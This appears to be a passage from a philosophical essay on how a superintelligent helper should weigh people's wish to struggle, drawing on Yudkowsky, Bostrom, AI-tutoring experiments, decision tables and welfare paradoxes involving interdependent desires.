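How far it is true depends on how many results the AI is trying to control and how many sets of rules it can choose from. Suppose there are $n$ close contests, each equally likely to go either way under any given set of rules, and that no rule simply states who wins. If the AI can foresee all the results and choose from $N$ unrelated sets of rules, the chance that at least one set makes every contest end as it would like is

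$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^{N}$$

With 1,000 sets of rules to choose from, the AI can almost certainly fix a single contest. It has about a 62% chance of fixing ten and about one chance in a thousand of fixing twenty. So an AI that makes rules for one climber could easily decide whether she succeeds, but one that makes a single short list of rules for billions of people can do very little to choose who succeeds at what. It could still affect how many people succeed overall, as a speed limit affects the number of accidents without anyone choosing who has them.

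The calculation also suggests that the rules should be simple. If the AI could set the strength of gravity to a hundred decimal places, it would have far more than 1,000 sets to choose from, and it could use the last few digits to choose who wins.

An older proposal has both features. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a superintelligent AI should start by working out what humankind would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, and should act where those wishes agree. He guessed that people would then choose a small set of background rules for everybody rather than ask the AI to perfect every detail of their lives. By rules he means regularities like those of nature, not legislation. One present rule is that people grow old, become weaker and die, which he thinks is a bad rule. The new rules should be few enough for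 a person to learn in a reasonable time.

He left these rules out of the AI's initial design because they were guesses, would make the AI harder to build, and might be difficult to remove later. An AI that could work out what people wanted should be able to discover such rules on its own. Leaving them out matters for the complaint about power because, if programmers imposed the background rules, everyone else would be living in the programmers' game, even if the AI never interfered again.

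The philosopher's version of this worry, that any helper this strong is a master, remains even if people choose the rules. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to remove it. He expected that people would want the AI to give civilisation emergency first aid and not to do humanity's work for it. Samantha Atkins objected that such an AI would still be an alien gift that fixed what humanity couldn't. He answered that humans would have designed it, and that it was meant to give people a breathing space in which to grow up. Very few people could responsibly attempt this plan. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, it is for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets.

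### Being the main character

Even if the rules are fixed, everyone knows them, and the AI never breaks them, the climber may still feel that her achievements don't matter much when something nearby could outdo them all. Yudkowsky takes up this complaint in *Amputation of Destiny*, which discusses the Culture, the society in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. Its citizens are healthy and rich, and live for about four hundred years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run everything important.

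The Culture has very complicated games, but Yudkowsky complains that they have no lasting consequences and don't become part of the story of a person's life. When people want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it rather than telling them to work it out for themselves. His main objection is to having the Minds around at all. He compares them with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Aslan had gathered an army before the four children arrived, and although they help to fight the White Witch, he is the one who defeats her. Yudkowsky thinks the children don't play an important part.

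In his view, it wouldn't help for the Minds to invent jobs for people, because a role can't give someone's life meaning if that is its only purpose and any Mind could fill it better in a moment. He recommends keeping superintelligent minds off the field where humans play, or else creating people with different emotions who don't mind being overshadowed. He prefers not to change the emotions of existing people in this way. He thinks they should be able to grow more intelligent at a pace that is good for them, and perhaps become Minds themselves.

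One reader objected that the Culture's people do need the Minds, because human civilisations have so often fallen to individuals who wanted glory or power. A society without Minds might have more main characters, but some of them would be conquerors. Another reader thought that letting people grow into Minds only postpones the problem. Somebody will want to grow as fast as possible, and once she has, she can make everyone else's efforts superfluous just as an AI could. It seems strange to prevent this by limiting how clever she may become, merely because other people aren't ready.

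A third reader was in favor of rigging the game. He proposed simulations run by superintelligences, in which each person could be a hero to newly created people who sincerely admired him. Those people would have false memories, but they would have preferences that made them glad, on finding out, to have believed they were saving the world with their best friends. The admiration and friendship would be real, but the proposal suits people who want to be admired better than people who want to be useful, because the world wouldn't really have needed saving.

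The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He argues that once machines can do all our work, they can also make much of our leisure pointless. If a machine could painlessly put knowledge in people's heads, nobody would have to study to gain it. Part of his answer is that people can take on artificial purposes, which are goals adopted to have something to strive for. If the goal includes reaching it by one's own efforts, as it does for Suits's golfer, no machine can reach it on one's behalf. Studying without the machine would then be masochism only for someone who wanted nothing but the knowledge.

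Artificial purposes are much less help to a doctor who went into medicine because people needed her. If a machine treats her patients better than she can, she could take up a game with very demanding rules about diagnosis, but nobody would need her to play it. Other people may still be able to give her some of what she has lost. A daughter might want her father, not a machine, to teach her to climb, and an AI couldn't take his place without denying her what she wants. But few patients seem likely to want a worse doctor for similar reasons, and it would be bad for them if they did.

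### How far a life is like a game

A game is a useful model for the parts of life that people enter voluntarily, for the sake of the struggle. Many people with other options choose such struggles. One reader of *High Challenge*, who described himself as fairly wealthy and quite fit, had spent just over 1,000 hours in three years playing the online game *World of Warcraft*. The climber is drawn to the north face in much the same way. In these cases it makes sense to ask whether the rules are fair and whether anyone has fixed the result.

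The worry about rigging makes less sense for an illness. A man with pneumonia hasn't entered a contest, and he has no complaint if a doctor guarantees his recovery. Most people would probably also accept a guarantee against famine. So an AI could guarantee the outcome of many struggles without rigging anything that anyone regarded as a game. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Amputation of Destiny*, where he says that people who need rescuing should be rescued as fast as possible. He doesn't think preventing suffering can give lasting meaning to a life, because eventually there would be nobody left to rescue.

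Much of life falls between climbing a mountain, which people do for the challenge, and having an illness, which they want cured. People don't take up a career or raise a child purely for the struggle, but many would feel cheated to learn that someone had arranged for them to succeed. The comparison with games is misleading here in one respect, because the result matters to other people. A new teacher may be willing to struggle so that her eventual success is her own, but if an AI lets her, her pupils have a worse year.

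Games also end. Nguyen's striving player can stop wanting to win as soon as the game is over, because she has the rest of her life to return to. If her whole life is the game, she has nothing to return to, and losing can't be a refreshing experience to discuss over a drink. One reader of *Free to Optimize* wanted to be able to drop out now and then and rest somewhere easier, because people can despair if a game is too painful. An AI that arranged challenges could offer places like that. They would lower the stakes somewhat but not remove them, just as a climber who goes home for the winter has still taken risks in the summer.

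It also matters who decides when a player may leave. A chess player can resign without asking anyone. According to TV Tropes, the AI in *Friendship Is Optimal* lets some people die if they ask to, but only when it is convinced that dying would satisfy their values.

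## Telling wanted frustration from unwanted frustration

Before an AI could decide whether to let someone quit, it would have to know whether she still wanted the struggle, which is hard to tell from the outside. A woman who has stared at the same chess puzzle for twenty minutes may be enjoying it or may be fed up.

### Why choices mislead

An AI could offer her the answer and see whether she takes it. But people who value a struggle may still take a shortcut, just as people on diets eat biscuits. Their choice also depends on how easy the shortcut is. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked a simulated AI assistant for help more often when asking cost less. It seems unlikely that the lower cost made them care less about solving the puzzles themselves.

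Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that the woman wants to solve her puzzles alone and that she just wants them solved. Suppose 70% of people who want to work alone would accept an offered answer, and 95% of the others would. If she accepts, the chance that she wants to work alone falls from 0.5 to 0.35/0.825, or about 0.42. If she refuses, it rises to 0.15/0.175, or about 0.86. Her refusal would be much stronger evidence than her acceptance, because only 5% of people who just want the puzzles solved would turn down an answer.

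Someone who can't change their situation can mislead the AI in the other direction. A nurse at a hospital that has been understaffed for years may say that the exhaustion is what makes the job worth doing. She may be right, or she may have come to praise what she can't change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's point that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. They add that preferences changed by learning are better informed than the old ones, but preferences that have adapted in this way are not.

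An AI could arrange a few months of normal shifts for the nurse and then ask her again. If she wanted the long shifts back, that would be good evidence that she valued them. If she didn't, she might have been making the best of things before, or she might now be taking a shortcut. The trial could also change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences started out weak or uncertain.

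There is also a limit that no amount of watching can remove. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that AI researchers often model a person's choices with the formula

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability that she chooses $c$, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is how much she can expect to value it, and $\beta$ is how reliably she chooses what she values. If we change the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$, every probability stays the same. So a self-loathing man who ruins his life on purpose makes exactly the same choices as a man who wants a good life and reliably does the opposite of what would give him one.

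Researchers normally assume that $\beta$ isn't negative, which rules out the second man. But the choices alone don't support this assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out the hypothesis that people act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. The assumption is sensible for nearly everyone, but an AI that relies on it is using a view about what people are like as well as a record of what they do.

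### Acting on a guess

Let $q$ be the chance that the woman wants to solve the puzzle alone. The AI can give her the full answer, give her a hint or stay silent, and these are worth different amounts to her depending on what she wants:

| The AI gives her | If she wants to solve it alone | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The full answer | −8 | 10 |
| A hint | 1 | 4 |
| Nothing | 6 | −2 |

The expected values are

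$$\text{answer: } -8q + 10(1-q) = 10 - 18q$$

$$\text{hint: } q + 4(1-q) = 4 - 3q$$

$$\text{silence: } 6q - 2(1-q) = 8q - 2$$

The answer and the hint are worth the same when $q$ is 6/15, or 0.4, and the hint and silence are worth the same when $q$ is 6/11, or about 0.55. The AI should therefore give her the answer when $q$ is below 0.4, give her a hint when $q$ is between 0.4 and about 0.55, and stay silent when $q$ is higher.

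The AI gives a hint only because it doesn't know which kind of person in the table she is. Another option would be better for either kind, but a hint does little harm to either. If $q$ is really 0.6, silence is worth 2.8, a hint 2.2, and the answer −0.8. An AI that wrongly thinks $q$ is 0.5 will give the hint, and one that wrongly thinks it is 0.35 will give the answer.

Some people want a hint more than they want the answer or no help at all, and a fuller model would include them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes education researchers' distinction between instrumental help-seeking, in which a learner asks for just enough help to carry on, and executive help-seeking, in which she asks someone to do the problem or the next step for her. A participant in a study of *HelpCoach* (2026), a tool that guides students in asking an AI for help,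 wanted solutions "in the middle ground" so that they would neither stay stuck nor give up learning.

### Asking her

If the AI could simply ask the woman what she wanted, and she answered correctly, it would stay silent with probability $q$ and give the answer otherwise. Asking would then be worth

$$6q + 10(1-q) = 10 - 4q$$

When $q$ is 0.5, this is 8, whereas the best the AI can do without asking is 2.5. Asking adds the most, 5.6, when $q$ is 0.4. It adds only 0.7 when $q$ is 0.05, because the AI would almost certainly be right to give her the answer anyway.

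But asking can spoil the challenge. If a chess program asks a player whether she wants to see the winning move, she learns that there is one. Suppose being asked makes the outcome worse by 5 for someone who wants to work alone and no worse for anyone else. Asking is then worth $10 - 9q$, and the AI should stay silent when $q$ is above 12/17, or about 0.71.

The question is also an offer, which raises the problem of shortcuts again. Suppose asking doesn't itself reduce the payoff, but half the people who want to work alone accept the offer. Those who accept get −8 instead of 6, so asking is worth $10 - 11q$, and silence is better when $q$ is above 12/19, or about 0.63.

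The AI could avoid some of this by asking her before she starts, "Do you want me to tell you when you've missed a win?" The question reveals nothing about a game she hasn't played yet, and she isn't tired or stuck when she answers. However, she has to predict how she will feel later, and she may be wrong about what kind of help will do her good.

### What happens when students get the answers

A student who wants to learn algebra usually wants difficulty only because it helps her learn, so she isn't quite like the climber. But a tutor still has to decide whether to leave her stuck for a while. According to *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), education researchers call this the assistance dilemma.

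Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors, both using OpenAI's GPT-4, on nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The experiment's four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment in detail.

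Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface, or GPT Tutor, which had the solutions and a list of common mistakes in its instructions and gave hints without giving away the answer. Everyone then took an exam without any help. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Students practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 0.28 | 0.32 |
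| GPT Base | 0.14 higher (48%) | 0.05 lower (17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.36 higher (127%) | No significant difference |

The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT Base answered that question correctly only 51% of the time, so its mistakes might have misled them. To test this, Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which it made mistakes more often with problems on which it made them less often. They concluded that the main cause was that students used it as a crutch.

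The students also misjudged how the tutors had affected them. Those with GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they hadn't. If an AI had asked these students whether its help was serving their education, they would have given sincere but misleading answers.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, some participants worked on fractions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The experimenters gave GPT-5 the solutions, so its mistakes can't explain much of the results. They then removed it without warning and set three more problems.

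In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. This gap may exaggerate the effect, because the experimenters excluded people who couldn't solve three of the practice problems, and weaker participants could pass that test by using the AI. The second experiment used a separate test at the start instead, and the gap shrank: AI users solved 71% and the control group 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

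In the second experiment, 61% of the people with access to the AI said they used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who mainly asked for hints and 89% for those who didn't use it. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test. But participants chose how to use the AI, so people who were less interested in fractions may have been more likely to ask for answers.

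*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) raises the same concern about choice in its review of other trials. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz and did not save a significant amount of time. Barcaui tested 120 people 45 days after they studied. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had not. Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on how much the writers learned.

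Not every trial finds that AI harms learning, and how an AI helps seems to matter more than whether it helps. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and the gain was still there a week later. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that requiring students to get three answers in a row right didn't by itself improve later learning. The results were more encouraging, though only marginally significant, when an AI tutor was part of that routine.

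These trials measured what people learned but didn't measure what they wanted. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, and many probably just wanted to finish. Doing worse on the last three problems may not have frustrated any desire of theirs. The Turkish students' practice scores counted towards their final grades, so they had a good reason to ask for answers whether or not they cared about mathematics. An AI that always withheld answers to help people learn would fail those who didn't want to learn.

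### "Don't help me even if I beg"

The climber can give the AI clearer instructions than these students did. The evening before her climb, she tells it, "Don't help me even if I beg." The next afternoon, she is exhausted and frightened on the north face, and she begs it for help.

The case for following her earlier wish is that she made it calmly and foresaw that she would beg. The request was meant for that situation, so it is useless to her if the AI ignores it as soon as she begs. She also couldn't make such an arrangement again, because she would know the AI would give in.

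The case for her present wish is that she now knows what the north face is like, and she is the one who has to endure it. Last night she was choosing for someone colder and more tired than she was. Suppose her desire for help now has an intensity of 9, and her desire to do without it still has an intensity of 3. On a theory that counts the satisfaction or frustration of a desire only while she has it, help is worth 9 − 3 = 6 to her and refusal is worth −6.

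*Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* argues instead that a person doesn't benefit if she gets what she wanted only after she has stopped wanting it, but that she can benefit from wanting something that has already happened. Suppose that once the climber is home, she will want to have climbed the face unaided, with an intensity of 7. If we count frustrated desires about the past in the same way as satisfied ones, refusal is now worth −6 + 7 = 1 and help is worth 6 − 7 = −1. On this view, the AI should refuse because of what she will want next week rather than what she wanted last night.

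But what she will want next week may depend on what the AI does. If it refuses, she may come home proud that she finished, and if it helps, she may come home grateful and think her instruction was silly. So she might approve of either choice afterwards.

This is also a difficulty for the view that the AI should follow her reflective wish, which is what she would want if she thought it over calmly, knowing what she knew at both times. Her reflective wish seems a better guide than either wish alone, since she would remember both why she wanted the climb and how cold it was. But the AI has to work out what she would conclude, and there may be no single answer.

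The AI can reduce the conflict by asking her more questions the evening before. She may want it to ignore begging that comes from tiredness or fear, but not from a broken leg. The AI has good reason to keep its promise if she is only tired, but much less if something happens that she didn't foresee. When it can't tell which is the case, it should usually help, because she can try the climb again after an unnecessary rescue but might not survive a mistaken refusal.

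### Which desire counts as the real one

People often try to settle conflicts like this by asking which desire belongs to the person's true self. In a 2024 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Joshua Knobe argues that their answers depend largely on which desire they think is good. He describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people think the craving isn't part of her true self, and philosophers have usually explained this by saying that she rejects it, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does.

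Knobe then reverses the case. Sandra now has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it, because her friends use the drug and she wants to fit in. If rejecting a desire made it foreign to her, her aversion would be foreign too. But according to Knobe, people tend to see the aversion as part of her true self, because they think it draws her towards something good.

In a third case, a student named Sandra feels drawn to one subject but thinks on reflection that she should study another. Neither choice seems especially good or bad. Knobe reports that most people think her unreflective desire is closer to her true self than the one she endorses.

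An observer who admires mountaineering will therefore tend to say that the climber's instruction reflects what she really wants, while one who thinks it reckless will tend to say that her begging does. An AI trained on such judgments would probably learn what the observers valued and treat that as what she really wanted. So an AI can't defend its choice just by pointing out that most people see one of her desires as the real one, though the experiments don't show that the observers are wrong about her or that reflection is a bad guide.

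### Aiming at something other than preferences

Since preferences are so hard to identify, an AI might do better to aim for standards that suit its role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. An AI tutor should act as a good tutor would, and a general assistant should act as a good assistant would. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and it doesn't apply her preferences from one setting to another without good reason. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't try to optimise her life.

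Role standards avoid part of the problem. GPT Tutor didn't need to work out what each student wanted, because it was instructed to give hints. But a general assistant helps the same woman with puzzles and tax returns, and she may want to struggle only with the puzzles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. To apply that standard to the climber, the AI would have to know whether she was begging on a passing impulse or because she had learned something important about what she valued.

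Kanwal and Tran still have an AI maximise an estimate of the person's wellbeing over time, but they restrict how it may do so. It shouldn't increase conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values beyond some limit, or do things she would later reject. It shouldn't change her preferences too much or too quickly, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

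The limit on inner conflict could go badly wrong for the climber. Kanwal and Tran measure the disagreement $D_t$ between the layers of her preferences at each time $t$, and require that

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later disagreement and $\varepsilon$ is the most that they allow. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1 and that we measure once an hour. On a ten-hour climb, the climber's body wants to go down and her values tell her to go on, so she scores 0.5 each hour, or 5 in total. On a cable car, she scores 0.8 once. If the limit is 3, the AI may support the cable car but not the climb. A more generous limit would allow both, but Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of limit open. Whoever sets it has to decide how much inner struggle is acceptable, which is what the climber wanted to decide for herself.

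Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter test by Carroll and colleagues, which approves a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, whatever the person's preferences are. In the puzzle example, a hint and the full answer are both worse than silence for someone who wants to work alone. The test therefore rejects both, even if there is only a 1% chance that the woman wants to work alone. At that probability, silence is worth −1.92 and the answer 9.82. Kanwal and Tran object that the test would often lead an AI to do nothing. They accept that their own approach needs further value judgments about which changes in a person count as improvements, and they want designers to make those judgments openly.

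In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to actively support human flourishing, with each user deciding what flourishing means for her. Some of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though the paper doesn't state those companies' policies. They think a user should be able to choose a system that simply follows instructions or one that holds her to her long-term goals. In their view, her consent distinguishes guidance from imposition.

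Consent helps with the puzzle, because the climber can choose what kind of helper she wants before she starts. But she consented to a helper that would refuse her, and now she wants to withdraw that consent. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that an AI with a long memory could put reflective values ahead of impulsive requests, which favours her earlier wish if the AI classifies her begging as an impulse. However, reflective desires aren't always better for the person who has them. Jeff, the wrongdoer with a sense of justice, wants a bad life only when he reflects.

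They also propose measuring whether an AI acts as a scaffold for growth or as a crutch. For example, the AI might count as successful if it helps someone finish a task while she learns to do it alone. This measure would have favoured GPT Tutor over GPT Base. However, it assumes that she wants to learn the task, and someone who just wants her tax return finished may find the lessons an imposition. It also leaves out a climber who enjoys a hard day out but does not want to improve.

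Developers face similar choices when they write rules for their models. Laukkonen and colleagues describe published specifications of a model's behaviour as a kind of contract between developers, users and regulators, and note that these tend to fail when the objective is vague or incomplete. A rule to respect the user's autonomy would be too vague to settle the climber's case, because she made both requests herself.

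Helpers that aim to widen people's options seem to need the least knowledge of what anyone wants. Kanwal and Tran explain that researchers often measure this aim, which they call empowerment, by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Suppose the AI leaves the woman a hint and the full answer in separate sealed envelopes. She can solve the puzzle alone, open the hint or open the answer. If each choice reliably leads to a different result, she has up to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment. If the AI reads the answer aloud, she can no longer solve the puzzle alone and has no empowerment over it. So such a helper leaves her the envelopes whatever $q$ is.

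That works well unless she finds the envelopes tempting. Suppose everyone who just wants the puzzle solved opens the answer, and so do 70% of those who want to work alone, while the rest ignore both envelopes. Leaving the envelopes is then worth $10 - 13.8q$, and leaving none is better when $q$ is above about 0.55, but a helper that only counts options will still leave them.

It would also disappoint the climber who wants no one to be able to lift her. She wants one of her options removed, which a helper that aims to widen her options has no reason to do. If we tell the helper to make an exception when she really wants fewer options, it has to work out what she really wants.

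## Wanting other people's lives to go unmanaged too

The climber's wish that no one be able to lift her is about her own climb. Suppose her brother, who never climbs, wants something broader. He thinks a life in which nothing important can go wrong is a poor one, and he doesn't want anyone to have it. He would prefer that no AI able to provide such lives exist.

If a man wants his neighbours' lives to go unmanaged too, an AI that serves many people can't satisfy him by leaving him alone. The AI frustrates this desire as long as it guarantees his neighbours' satisfaction, even if he lives in a forest and never hears about them.

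A natural compromise is to set up separate communities. The AI could reserve an island where it guarantees nothing, and let anyone move there. Suppose the brother wants his own life to be free of guarantees (intensity 6) and wants the same for everyone else (intensity 10):

| What the AI does | His score |
|---|---|
| Guarantees everyone's satisfaction, including his | −6 − 10 = −16 |
| Leaves him alone on the island | 6 − 10 = −4 |
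| Stops guaranteeing anyone's satisfaction | 6 + 10 = 16 |

The island makes him 12 points better off, so it is well worth offering. But making it bigger or adding more islands won't satisfy his other wish while anyone elsewhere still has a guarantee. (Nor would it satisfy his sister, since an AI that chooses to stay away could still come.)

### Contradictions between two people

The brother's wish is unusual, but ordinary desires about other people can cause a worse problem. The paradox of desire can arise between two people even if neither wants to be badly off. In an example from Skow, A's only desire is that B be well off, and B's only desire is that A be badly off. They might be a fond father and his resentful daughter. On the simple desire-satisfaction theory, there are two possibilities:

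- If the daughter is well off, the father has what he wants, so he is well off. But then she doesn't have what she wants, so she is badly off.
- If the daughter is not well off, the father doesn't have what he wants, so he is badly off. But then she has what she wants, so she is well off.

Skow uses this pair against desire theorists who avoid the original paradox by denying that anyone can want to be badly off. They would also have to deny that two people can have this pattern of desires, which he finds even harder to accept.

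The contradiction is less likely if they want other things too. Suppose their desires about each other both have an intensity of 10. If the father's other desires add up to 20, he is well off however his daughter is doing, so her wish is frustrated and there is no contradiction. The contradiction arises only if both have other desires that add up to between about −10 and 10, so an AI could remove it by greatly improving either life.

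Before Jerzak described Mal and Ben, *The liar paradox and desire* (Pruss, 2009) described a similar pair that doesn't depend on a theory of welfare. Malefa's only desire is that none of Bonnie's desires be satisfied, and Bonnie's only desire is that all of Malefa's be satisfied. As with Mal and Ben, each desire is satisfied if and only if it isn't, so an AI that only counts satisfied preferences would have trouble with them too.

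Pruss considers the view that whether Malefa has her desire depends on what Bonnie wants. Like Jerzak, he has doubts about this, in his case because he is inclined to think that what someone desires depends on her own mind.

He also considers an idea from Plato's *Gorgias*, in which Socrates argues that a tyrant who has his enemies killed doesn't really desire their deaths, because he really wants happiness. If nobody really desires another person's harm, Malefa may not have the desire she seems to have. Pruss is uncomfortable using a paradox to support such a substantial claim about human nature. The claim also seems false, since some people do appear to want others to suffer.

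### When welfare depends on other people's welfare

Skow doesn't apply his idea that satisfaction comes in degrees to the father and daughter, but it works for them. Suppose each point of her welfare adds half a point to his, and each point of his takes half a point from hers. This is what Skow's straight line gives if both desires have an intensity of 10 and welfare can't go above 20 or below −20. If the father's other desires come to 2 and the daughter's to 3, their welfare levels are

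$$W_A = 2 + 0.5\,W_B, \qquad W_B = 3 - 0.5\,W_A$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$W_A = 2 + 0.5\,(3 - 0.5\,W_A) = 3.5 - 0.25\,W_A$$

The only solution is $W_A = 2.8$ and $W_B = 1.6$. We can also find it by repeated guessing. If we start from zero for both, the next guesses are 2 and 3, then 3.5 and 2, then 3 and 1.25, and they settle at 2.8 and 1.6. In Skow's original example, where the two people have no other desires, both welfare levels are zero.

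Economists have studied such systems for decades, mostly to understand altruism. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when people whose utilities depend on one another's have definite utilities for each way of dividing up goods. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, allow for spite as well as love. For two people, one of their examples has the form

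$$u_1 = f + a\,u_2, \qquad u_2 = g + b\,u_1$$

where $f$ and $g$ are what each person gets from her own life, and $a$ and $b$ are how much each cares about the other. The solution, as long as $ab$ isn't 1, is

$$u_1 = \frac{f + ag}{1 - ab}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{g + bf}{1 - ab}$$

Bergstrom's method uses dominant-diagonal matrices, and in this example it works if $a$ and $b$ both lie between −1 and 1. Heifetz and colleagues require only that $ab$ be less than 1. If one person loves and the other hates, $ab$ is negative, so this condition always holds. But if $ab$ is below −1, repeated guessing moves away from the solution, and an AI would have to solve the equations directly.

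Mutual love can cause more trouble than love on one side and hate on the other. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, give three examples:

- If each person's welfare is 1 plus the other's, there is no solution, because each would have to be better off than the other.
- If each person's welfare is the square root of the other's, both could be at 0 or both could be at 1. Two people who love each other could be happy together or unhappy together, and nothing determines which.
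- If each person's welfare is what she gets from her own life plus twice the other's welfare, there is one solution, but it is absurd. When both get 1 from their own lives, both have a welfare of −1. If one of them then gets 2, her welfare falls to about −1.33 and the other's falls to about −1.67.

An AI that followed the arithmetic in the last example would try to help a devoted couple by making their own lives worse. Having exactly one solution for each set of actions is therefore not enough. Ray and Vohra call a system coherent only if it also meets a condition that stops these effects from growing without limit.

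### Leaving out desires about other people

An AI could avoid all this by ignoring what people want for each other. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated personal preferences, about what a person has or does herself, from external preferences, about what other people have or do. He objected that counting external preferences lets some people count more than once. Suppose ten people want a swimming pool, twelve want a theatre, and five who will use neither prefer the pool because they admire swimmers. The theatre wins by twelve to ten if we count only personal preferences, but the pool wins by fifteen to twelve if we count external ones too.

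Dworkin's restriction would make the AI's task much easier. The AI would count the brother's wish about his own life but not his wish about everybody else's, so the island would satisfy every wish of his that counted. But he would still be frustrated. Dworkin was writing about which preferences should influence political decisions, and a desire left out of a decision can still affect someone's welfare.

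The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower restriction, which would exclude antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He based utilitarian ethics on goodwill towards other people, and thought goodwill towards someone can't require us to help him hurt a third person. His restriction would exclude Malefa's desire and the daughter's, but probably not the brother's, because the brother sincerely thinks people are better off without guarantees.

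The choice between these restrictions can change whom an AI helps. Suppose it can either add 5 to what the father gets from his own life or add 4 to what his daughter gets from hers. The table gives the sum of their welfare levels in each case, with only the desires that the AI counts:

| Desires about each other that the AI counts | Help the father | Help the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (Dworkin) | 7 + 3 = 10 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
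| Only his love for her (Harsanyi) | 8.5 + 3 = 11.5 | 5.5 + 7 = 12.5 |
| Both | 6.8 − 0.4 = 6.4 | 4.4 + 4.8 = 9.2 |

Under Dworkin's restriction, the AI helps the father because it ignores how much he cares about his daughter. The restriction is simple, but ignoring this is a serious drawback, because many people care more about their children than about most things in their own lives. The restriction would also exclude the wish that humanity keep flourishing after one's death. The AI might count the preferences of future people instead, but whether there are any future people may depend on what it decides.

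*Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2006) argues for counting only private valuations of a project's benefits, and leaving out altruistic ones, if people's concern for others respects those others' private preferences. A father who wants his daughter to have whatever she wants meets this condition. The brother doesn't, because he wants his neighbours to go without guarantees they would like.

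Harsanyi's restriction gives up less, but it leaves some problems unsolved. If two people each want only that the other be well off, the simple theory allows both to be well off or both to be badly off, and the restriction doesn't help because neither desire is antisocial. It can also be hard to tell which preferences are external. The brother might say that he wants to live in a world where people look after themselves, which sounds like a preference about his own life.

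### Rights and unanimous preferences

Another way to handle wishes like his is to give everyone the right to decide some things about their own lives. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even minimal rights of this kind can conflict with what everybody prefers. If you would rather have pink walls at home than white ones, for example, you should get to have them even if most people would prefer your walls to be white. Sen showed that no rule for making social choices can always meet these three conditions:

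- The rule works whatever preferences people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- At least two people each have some choice between two options that is theirs alone to decide.

His example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. As Econlib retells it, Mr. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Mr. Lewd read it. Mr. Lewd most wants Mr. Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

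If each man decides about his own reading, nobody reading the book is better than Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. Society's preferences therefore go in a circle, and whichever option we choose, another is better.

The brother and a neighbour could be in the same position. Suppose an AI can manage one of their lives or neither. The brother most wants it to manage neither, but he would rather be managed himself than see his neighbour go soft from being managed. The neighbour most wants it to manage the brother, because he thinks that would do the brother good, but he would rather be managed himself than have the AI manage nobody. If each decides for himself, the brother refuses and the neighbour accepts, so the AI manages the neighbour, even though both would prefer it to manage the brother.

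The neighbour could agree to give up his AI if the brother agreed to be managed by one. But the brother would then want to break the deal, because he would rather nobody were managed.

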